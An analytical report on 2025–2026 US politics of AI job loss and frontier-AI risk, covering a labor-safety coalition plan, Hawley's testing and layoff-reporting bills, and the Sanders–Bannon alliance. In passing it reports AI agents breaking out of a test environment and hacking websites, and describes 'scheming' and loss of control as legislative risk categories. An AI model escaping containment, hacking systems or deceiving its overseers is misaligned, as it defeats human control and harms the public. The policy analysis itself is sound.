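The two anticipate the objection that unrest will come too late. They reply that frontier models need enormous investment and investors want evidence of profits, so companies must release products as they go. They therefore expect automation to spread before models can threaten humanity. But a company can earn large profits from tools that help workers without replacing them, and investors may keep funding labs for years because they expect profits later. A lab could also use its best model for its own research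 before selling it to anyone. Pressure from investors makes an early warning somewhat more likely, but Karnofsky's order of events remains quite possible.

The third step is the weakest, because workers and safety advocates want to ban different things. Their interests coincide only on models that don't exist yet, since a ban on research would leave in place the system that already does the clerk's job. The clerk would gain more from a ban on deployment, meaning the use of AI at work. Sterri and Skjelbred, who wrote the plan, consider a deployment ban dangerous because investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to collapse, and companies would then release much more powerful systems all at once.

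*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) offers some evidence that governments haven't tried to buy off workers with compensation. The two political scientists used a language model to classify what members said about AI and work in 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55 percent concerned investment and support for adopting AI, 22 percent regulation and restriction, 21 percent training and 2 percent compensation.

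This is less encouraging for a ban than it looks. Politicians may turn to payments later, once many people have lost their jobs and there is more to compensate. The "regulation and restriction" category includes moratoria, but also giving workers a say over new systems, limiting surveillance and taxing robots. Even in 2026, less than 1 percent of all speeches were about AI and work.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that radical-right parties, which tend to attract workers whose jobs are exposed to automation, joined the mainstream right in supporting AI adoption. Bannon and Hawley look unusual compared with those parties. A ban on research has to cover every country with a leading lab, so an American populist revolt would not be enough even if it succeeded.

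American unions would not all join a campaign to ban frontier AI research. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin 2026) reports that the building trades are already gaining from the boom in data centers, which a ban would presumably shrink. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) finds blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides, though it argues that construction unions could use their position to demand safety and job protection from AI companies. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria 2026) reports that leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. Union policy could therefore change, but members who object to AI at work might still be content with a better contract.

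The strongest reason against the plan is the harm it could do. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that, because workers must "feel the pain," safety advocates might temporarily oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income. They admit that rapid unemployment could add to the danger by increasing the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI and by helping authoritarian movements that would make an international agreement harder.

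It would also mean opposing what unions are asking for now. The first brief in a series that the Economic Policy Institute produced with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute called for stronger unemployment insurance, and the second is *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. Safety advocates who had lobbied against unemployment insurance could hardly ask the same unions to join them a year later. Sterri and Skjelbred see this difficulty and propose, in a journal article, that some advocates speed up automation while others build the coalition. They concede that the arrangement might be self-defeating if it became public.

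Advocates could drop that part of the plan, help unions win protections, and ask for limits on frontier research in return. If the two philosophers are right, the protections would make workers less angry and less likely to want a ban. Nobody has measured how large that effect is, but the damage from working against potential allies is easy to foresee.

Even a successful labor movement might ban AI safety research. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that workers could come to oppose it on the grounds that it leads to the systems that replace them. They think the best outcome is a ban that stops labs from making models more capable but lets safety research continue. A union has little reason to make that distinction unless safety researchers explain it when the union drafts its demands.

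## Senate bills on worker protection and frontier AI

In the fall of 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced two AI bills in the Senate with Democrats, one on dangerous models with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and one on job losses with Mark Warner of Virginia. The bill on dangerous models also mentions labor markets, so it comes closer than most federal legislation to treating the two fears as one problem. But the mention would change little about what companies have to do. Neither bill seems to have left committee by early December 2026.

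### The testing bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff have experience with classified work. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many.

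The threshold could go out of date, because a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would escape the law. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

Testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident," which the bill defines as an incident involving any of the following:

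- loss of control of the system
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use it as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
- an attempt at any of these

The definition of loss of control includes any behavior contrary to instructions, so it would cover a chatbot that swears after its developer told it not to. The phrase about labor markets is undefined. Because it joins its three harms with "and," a collapse in hiring would count under a literal reading only if civil liberties and competition also eroded, though a court would probably not read it that way.

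### A developer about to release a model

Under the bill, a company training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have to participate in the program from the time it first took steps to start the training run. It would also have to hand over whatever the department requested to run the program, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy). The company could not sell access to the model or publish the weights unless it met both requirements.

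The department's testers would then try to defeat the model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. If the model escaped its closed environment in, say, 6 of 200 trials, the department would give the company a formal report on the risk, and the company could release the model the next day. The ban on release applies only to companies that don't cooperate. The bill sets no passing grade and gives the department no power to block a model based on the test results.

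The bill requires the program to "offer" testing but does not specify that tests must finish before a release. Supporters describe a stricter requirement. MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, that developers would have to submit systems for testing before deployment. The group also signed the joint statement with unions on federal AI rules.

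Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a summary of the tests and a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, then update both every year until the program expired after seven years. The department would also have to draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, including "potential nationalization." In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal promised that the bill would give the public information too. But the testing would be classified, and the bill doesn't require the department to publish anything.

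If the company refused to hand over the weights, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is under 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so a large developer might choose to pay the minimum rather than comply. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), an article on a blog that follows security legislation, noted that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers, but called the duty to supply information, with a fine behind it, a "de facto regulatory scheme." It also noted that the bill provides no new money, a serious weakness for a program that must hire people as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

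The ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it covers only giving outsiders access to a model, and OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own test. If the model was above the threshold, the department could have examined it earlier and perhaps warned the company, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to change the test.

### What the labor clause changes

Researchers can observe a model trying to escape in a laboratory, but they can't observe job losses across a labor market there. The closest available test would give the model 100 tasks that insurance clerks do and count how many it completes. A score of 80 would measure the model's ability, but whether clerks lose their jobs also depends on how many insurers buy the software and how their customers respond.

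The bill also requires an estimate for each system, which makes little sense for job losses. If rival models already complete 78 of the 100 tasks, the new model adds almost nothing, even if all of them together are eliminating thousands of jobs. By contrast, a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous whatever its rivals can do. Economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has already eliminated, so a testing team is unlikely to predict the effect of one model before its release.

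A rival bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would pay for the measurement that S. 2938 assumes is possible. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports that the bill sets aside $7 million over five years for prizes to people who develop ways to measure how far AI can automate tasks. The results are meant to improve forecasts of AI's effects on workers and would not determine whether a company may release a model.

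If Congress deleted the labor clause, developers would still have to participate and hand over materials, and the ban and the fine would be the same. The secretary would also still have to tell Congress whether the systems threaten economic competition "including in labor markets," because a separate part of the bill requires that.

The clause would matter only when the department requested information. Developers would have to supply whatever the program needed, so a secretary who cared about jobs could demand, for example, records of which occupations a company trained its model to replace. A company that refused would face the daily fine. But the secretary would decide whether to use this power, and the department has little experience with labor markets.

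The sponsors tied the bill to worker protection more closely than its text does. Hawley mentioned "labor protections" alongside national security when he introduced it, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body to check models for threats to labor markets. But according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the memo they gave reporters listed only loss of control and use as a weapon as examples of what the program would look for.

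### A listed company that cuts 300 jobs

Hawley and Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, S. 3108, on November 5, 2025. Hawley justified it by citing "experts" who project that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Dario Amodei has forecast the same range.

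The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department each quarter the number of layoffs, hires, posts left unfilled and people in retraining "substantially due" to AI. The department would have 180 days to decide which privately held companies must also report.

Take a listed insurer that adopts software for reading medical bills and cuts 300 jobs between January and March. The jobs fall into five groups:

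| What happened | Jobs | Would the insurer report them? |
|---|---|---|
| It laid off clerks whose bills the software now reads | 90 | Yes, as layoffs |
| It closed an office that it had long planned to close, where software had taken over part of the work | 60 | Unclear |
| It laid off sales staff when it stopped selling in one state | 50 | No |
| It did not replace clerks who quit, because the software does their work | 70 | Yes, as unfilled posts |
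| It abolished posts that had been empty for over a year | 30 | No, because nobody held them in the previous quarter |

The insurer could report 160 lost jobs or 220, depending on how it reads "substantially." It would separately report, say, 10 technicians it hired to run the software and 25 clerks it was retraining.

Its report would be due by April 30. By May 30 the Labor Department would have to send Congress a summary and publish it, with the underlying data, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website. Every six months the department would also publish an estimate of AI's net effect. The bill requires it to protect the confidential information of privately held companies but has no such rule for listed ones, so reporters might be able to find the insurer's figures. But federal statistical agencies usually keep individual companies' answers confidential, and the department might publish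 only totals by industry.

The 300 people would get no severance pay, extra notice or right to challenge the numbers. The bill contains no penalty for a company that reports late or not at all, although Hawley had put a fine of $1 million a day in the testing bill five weeks earlier. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company lied about whether AI was a substantial cause of the layoffs.

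### Attributing a layoff to AI

The bill has companies count layoffs that are substantially due to AI, but a summary by employment lawyers, National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), describes them as layoffs that have "substantially increased" because of AI. A company that laid off 100 people because of AI every quarter would report 100 each time under the bill, but might report nothing under the summary's wording because the number never rises.

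Some layoffs that AI causes would not meet the test. Suppose AI makes each of a company's 1,000 programmers 10 percent more productive, and the company needs no extra software. It can now do the same work with 909 people, so it dismisses the other 91. The company's lawyers could defend reporting zero AI layoffs, because the bill counts only people whose own functions AI replaced or automated, and the remaining programmers still do the same kind of work that the 91 did.

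Companies that hide or exaggerate AI's role in their public announcements could do the same in these reports. Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada, who introduced the House version, says companies use AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The published total would then leave out some AI layoffs and include others that AI didn't cause, and nobody could tell which error was larger.

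New York adopted a similar rule in 2025, requiring companies that file mass-layoff notices to disclose whether AI was involved. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Many employers cite AI when they announce cuts, so some seem more willing to mention it to investors than to a state labor department. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Employers would probably respond the same way to a federal law without definitions or penalties.

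Other proposals set different thresholds for disclosure. The PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, Roll Call reports, so the insurer's closed office would count if the software played any part. A June 2026 House draft would require disclosure when AI was a "substantial factor," along with an estimate of the percentage of job losses it caused. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), the draft protects employers who estimate in good faith and would give the Labor Secretary 300 days to explain how to judge whether a factor is substantial. The House rule is more workable, although an employer that had never looked closely could give a low estimate in good faith.

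*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief by the research group GovAI on six labor bills from the previous year, leaves open how reliably layoffs can be attributed to AI. At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested a way around the problem that wouldn't require employers to explain their motives. The government could link surveys of which firms use AI to records of hiring and wages, then compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that didn't.

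That method measures averages and can't show why a particular clerk lost her job. A law that gave displaced workers extra benefits would require that information. S. 3108 is only meant to inform Congress, so linked records would serve most of its purpose without establishing why each person lost a job. Company reports would still have the advantage of arriving within 60 days of the quarter's end, and they might embarrass individual employers.

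Neither version of the Jobs Impacts Clarity Act would count jobs that companies never created, because a job must have been occupied during the previous quarter. Both would therefore miss part of the main harm that payroll data suggest, which is fewer openings for people starting out. They would also miss work that moves outside companies. Palagashvili testified that solo self-employment has risen disproportionately since early 2024 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though she did not claim that AI caused the rise.

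### Why the two subjects are in separate bills

The Senate sends each bill to the committee that handles its main subject, so S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee and S. 3108 to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Separate bills let a senator vote to count layoffs without also voting to give the government copies of AI models. Neither bill requires the Labor Department to share its figures with the Energy Department's testers, who would need them to say anything useful about labor markets.

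Members of both chambers have tried to put the two subjects in one bill. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft, which her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* sets out title by title. The draft combined quarterly reports on AI and jobs with an Energy Department testing program much like Hawley's, and it also covered children's safety, copyright, data centers and bias against conservatives. A long bill gives more people a reason to support or oppose it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the draft for its copyright rules and for having the Energy Department study nationalization, neither of which concerned jobs.

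In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft with the rule on layoff notices. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covers advanced models and the workforce in separate titles and does not treat job loss as an AI accident. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. Even mass layoffs would not meet this definition. This arrangement is more honest than the labor clause in S. 2938 because each danger gets rules that fit it.

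Labor advocates, civil society groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft, which would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte planned to introduce it as several bills because it fell under several committees (Beecher Local (2026), *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). In July he and Trahan introduced the part on advanced models separately as the Frontier Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

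### The bills up to December 2026

Neither of Hawley's bills gained many cosponsors. The American Institute of Physics page *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* listed two Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones for S. 3108. S. 2938 began with Blumenthal as its only cosponsor, and Blackburn joined in March 2026. According to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), her seat on the Commerce Committee might win the bill a hearing, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In August, The Center Square reported that no federal framework for AI had advanced out of committee in either chamber.

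| Proposal | Known sponsors | Rules for advanced models | Rules on jobs | Furthest step reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Yes | One clause | Referred to committee |
| S. 3108 | Hawley, Warner, one other Democrat | No | Yes | Referred to committee |
| House version of S. 3108 | Horsford, two others | No | Yes | Referred to committee |
| PREPARE Act | Three Republicans, two Democrats | No | Yes | Subcommittee hearing |
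| Blackburn draft | Blackburn | Yes | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan, four others | Yes | Yes | Draft; Frontier Act taken from it |

Horsford introduced the House version of the reporting bill in June with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam. Its text matches the Senate's almost word for word and also contains no penalty. S. 2938 seems to have no House companion, although it partly overlaps with the Frontier Act and with a proposal from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require AI companies to build in a kill switch.

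The PREPARE Act got further than either of Hawley's bills. It would encourage companies to share data voluntarily, which makes it easier for business to accept. Its sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, chairs the subcommittee that held the July hearing. Warner has moved toward milder measures. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists a newer Warner bill, the Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, that relies on a voluntary scheme. He and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, have also proposed a commission to study AI and jobs.

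The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed a September proposal from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona to tax technology companies and spend the money on workers (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). In October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed extending unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

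Interest in advanced models also rose in September, for reasons unrelated to work. Solender reports that when Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their letter cited swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites. Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, a power S. 2938 does not grant (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed the lack of consensus partly on Trump's opposition to regulation.

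### Whether concern about jobs won sponsors for testing

The best evidence of a shift from job loss to loss of control is Senator Marsha Blackburn's record. Her office's December announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed quarterly job reports but no testing program, and Steve Bannon endorsed the plan at that stage. Three months later, her draft included both the reports and a testing program, and she signed on to S. 2938 the same week.

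But the December list also covered children, musicians and conservative speech, so any of these could have been Blackburn's main concern. In April, her office gathered endorsements, including one that praised the testing program because of "AI superintelligence" and the strategic risks of advanced systems (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*).

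If concern about jobs led senators to support testing, some of those who back worker bills should also have backed S. 2938. None of the five senators behind the PREPARE Act is a known sponsor of S. 2938. Warner had not cosponsored it when S. 3108 appeared, although he had just written a bill with Hawley. The lists may have grown since, and senators decline to cosponsor bills for many reasons, including dislike of the sponsor. With so few names, the lack of overlap is only weak evidence against this explanation, but it is consistent with the September letter, in which the sponsors based their argument on hacking.

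The labor clause could have made the bill easier for Hawley himself to champion, an effect that wouldn't appear in sponsor lists. A senator who campaigns for working people can more easily defend a testing program to his supporters if it also monitors AI's effect on their jobs. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly praised the bill as protecting "our national security, our families, and our workforce."

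All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who is likely to become its chair and decide which bills get hearings, published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). S. 2938 may therefore have to compete with a bill of hers.

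## The alliance of Sanders, Bannon and the unions

Few of the senators who sponsored worker bills also sponsored a testing bill, but outside Congress, people worried about job loss have appeared alongside people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on those dangers, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Bernie Sanders spoke, followed by Steve Bannon. Two union presidents, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, were also on the program.

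### What the speakers said

Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders told them that AI "has the potential to eliminate tens of millions of jobs" and could make it harder for young people to start working. Shepard and Birnbaum report that he also warned that AI smarter than people would escape human control, and complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI.

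Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk." He shared Sanders's complaint about corporate power, and *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he told the audience Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs." Neither article quotes him on layoffs, which had been his main subject a year earlier.

The two articles don't quote the union presidents either, but both women have stated their views elsewhere. A month later, Shuler called AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), a Swedish report on the midterms. Weingarten went further, saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *LABOR NEWS—AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the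 priority’*. The AFL-CIO's written principles don't mention AI that escapes human control, so Weingarten was speaking for her own union, not the whole federation.

Jobs were one of many subjects discussed. Two parents described conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves, and other sessions covered bias against women and automated weapons. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had also listed Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, among the participants.

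The Assembly grew out of a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes about 90 guests, including union representatives, church leaders and Trump supporters, who did not know who else was coming until they walked in. In March the institute published the resulting declaration of 34 principles, which Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups backed, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

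In its preamble to the declaration, the institute connects the two fears in one sentence, warning of a "race to replace" in which AI takes over from people first as creators and companions, then in most jobs and in decision-making (Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026)). *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument. But the institute wrote the preamble, so a union's support for the principles is weak evidence that the union accepts the connection.

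### Sanders from 2025 to 2026

Sanders raised both fears early. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI Doomsday Scenario That Worries Top Experts*, an interview from the summer of 2025, is mostly about employers using AI to hold down wages and break unions. Sanders, who had just been talking to one of the field's leading experts, also brought up the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

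That October Sanders concentrated on jobs. His staff on the Senate labor committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years (Senate HELP Committee minority staff, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, 2025). They got the number by asking ChatGPT to read the government's descriptions of occupations and predict which tasks machines could do. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) puts the total at up to 97 million, about 59 percent of the 163.6 million people now employed.

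The estimate is poor evidence about future unemployment because it covers what machines could do, and employers often don't use AI for everything it can do. Some of the results are also hard to believe, such as the loss of 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs, since much of nursing is physical. The staff acknowledged that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." But when Sanders repeated the number in the Senate in February 2026, he called the report "well-researched" and left out ChatGPT's role (Congressional Record, 2026). The "tens of millions" he cited at the Assembly is easier to defend.

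The staff report's summary presents even AI that builds AI as a labor problem, with a warning that software engineers are creating replacements "who in turn could create their own replacements." Safety researchers worry about the same ability because a system that improves itself could advance faster than people can supervise it.

Sanders again raised both lost jobs and experts' belief that AI could soon surpass human intelligence on CNN on December 28, 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* quotes him suggesting a moratorium on data centers to slow AI down. In February he visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to Transformer.

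In his February 25 Senate speech, Sanders repeated the 100 million figure and spent most of the first half on jobs. He then said that many experts, including the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, had told him people could lose control to AI. He gave both job loss and loss of control as reasons for a moratorium.

Loss of control became more prominent after that. The first finding in the March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences." In late April, Sanders held a panel of American and Chinese scientists on the danger to humanity (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). By August he was asking AI companies to pause, in a letter his office published. On September 3 he announced a bill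 to ban superintelligence, and the announcement did not mention jobs (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

### Bannon from 2025 to 2026

Bannon began with jobs, responding to AI executive Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast of white-collar job losses. He told his *War Room* audience to expect "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30" unless the country got ahead of the problem (Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025)). He also told Axios that the subject would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

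Bannon was already familiar with the idea that machines could displace humanity itself. *War Room* had employed a "transhumanism editor," Joe Allen, for several years. In October 2025 Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

In a May 2026 letter, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the government vet AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Bannon had been warning Trump's supporters about jobs for more than a year and quoted him saying the letter "takes us next level." The phrase suggests he saw the demand for vetting as an escalation of the same campaign.

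### Whether one fear led to the other

Sanders and Bannon both shifted their public emphasis from jobs toward loss of control, the order organizers hope voters will follow. But each had taken up loss of control within months of his first prominent warnings about jobs, which casts doubt on the idea that the first fear produced the second. The dates also help test three other explanations for the shift.

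| Possible cause | Date | What Sanders had already done | What Bannon had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay on slowing down | September 12–13, 2026 | Announced the superintelligence bill | Asked Trump to vet models |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | Warned the Senate about loss of control | Asked Trump to vet models |
| New Orleans meeting | January 2026 | Raised loss of control in interviews | Signed the call for a prohibition |

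Amodei's essay came too late to explain either man's position. He promised to limit work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. According to Shepard and Birnbaum, his two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He also asked policymakers to require more transparency and encourage outside audits.

The essay helped Sanders make his case at the Assembly two days later because he could cite the industry's own warnings. He called the companies' pledges a start but not enough, arguing that someone racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes. The essay also drew attention to an event the institute had already planned.

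The break-in probably changed what Sanders asked for. In March he wanted to stop data center construction, and by September he wanted to ban a type of AI system. His September announcement describes OpenAI's agents in detail and adds that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar incidents. Bannon's letter to Trump came two months before the break-in.

Contact with people who work on AI safety is the explanation that best fits the dates. Sanders usually credited experts when he talked about loss of control, beginning with the 2025 phone call. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, joined Sanders's April panel. According to Common Dreams, Sanders also scheduled Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in, to brief senators on September 16. The institute organized the statement that Bannon signed, and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads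 the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the May letter with Bannon.

Sanders's concern about AI may still have been part of the reason for the contact, since a senator who thought AI was harmless would probably not have visited Berkeley. Transformer's explanation is that Sanders became concerned first because his politics are about unaccountable billionaires, and a few companies racing to build superintelligence fit that description. Bannon's attacks on "oligarchs" are consistent with this explanation. If it is right, anger at the owners led both men to each of their fears about AI, and layoffs were only one reason for that anger.

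Their records can't settle the question, partly because politicians choose subjects to suit their positions. Sanders is his party's senior member on the labor committee, so he would naturally publish a report on jobs even if another issue worried him more. His record is some evidence against Anton Leicht's prediction that the jobs issue will drive catastrophe out of politics, though it is only one senator's. He is the senator most associated with the jobs message, and he wrote one of the strictest bills on catastrophe.

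### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the bill on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Josh Hawley's testing bill, by contrast, would not give the government power to block a model that tested badly.

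An offender could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty," as Sanders and Casar call it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The term usually means forced dissolution.

The hardest part of the bill is its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, the term includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could argue that models already on sale meet that test. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people. Sanders told the Senate in February that AI "can lie" and "can cheat." Yet Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

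Much of the bill's value to workers depends on this definition. A strict reading would require companies to withdraw some of the software that is replacing clerks and programmers, while a loose one would ban only systems that nobody has built.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Steinhauser praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach." Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call names a Republican sponsor, although Republicans including Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy of Texas spoke at the Assembly.

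Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and Congress had little time to consider it. The House had been scheduled to leave Washington on September 17, six days before Sanders released the bill, and return after the November elections. Shepard and Birnbaum expected the short session after the elections to focus on the Pentagon's budget. Like the other AI bills, this one will expire with the current Congress. Trump, who told the United Nations the day before the release that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," could veto any later version.

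The bill also separates Sanders from part of the labor left. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with "doomers" against people who think such fears are another form of hype. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue from the left that these fears are hype, so they could support Sanders on layoffs and still consider his main AI bill a mistake.

### Where Sanders and Bannon part

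The organizers wanted the Assembly to push Congress to work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders shared that aim, but Bannon wanted executive action instead. Two weeks later, Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that was closer to Bannon's request than to Sanders's bill, but much weaker than compulsory vetting. There is no evidence that the Assembly influenced the accord.

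The two men disagree most sharply about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence, and he points to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating AI at home. Their proposals overlap a little, because Sanders's bill lists export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. A president could also use a chip ban as leverage for a treaty if he were willing to lift it.

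Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing." Bannon acknowledged that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion of the president" and said they were trying to rise above partisanship. Both plans need Trump, though, since only he can sign the executive order Bannon wants or open the talks Sanders wants. The day before they spoke, Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

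Sanders has the more detailed tax plan. In June he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund that he estimates would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year (Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026)). Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, just under 5 percent of the fund, which is a plausible return.

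The fund conflicts with Sanders's superintelligence bill. If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, investors value the companies at $14 trillion, partly because they hope for profits from far more capable models. If Congress banned those models, the stock would probably fall, and so would the fund's payments. Bannon also complains that companies keep the gains and leave the public with the risk, but he doesn't seem to have proposed a comparable tax.

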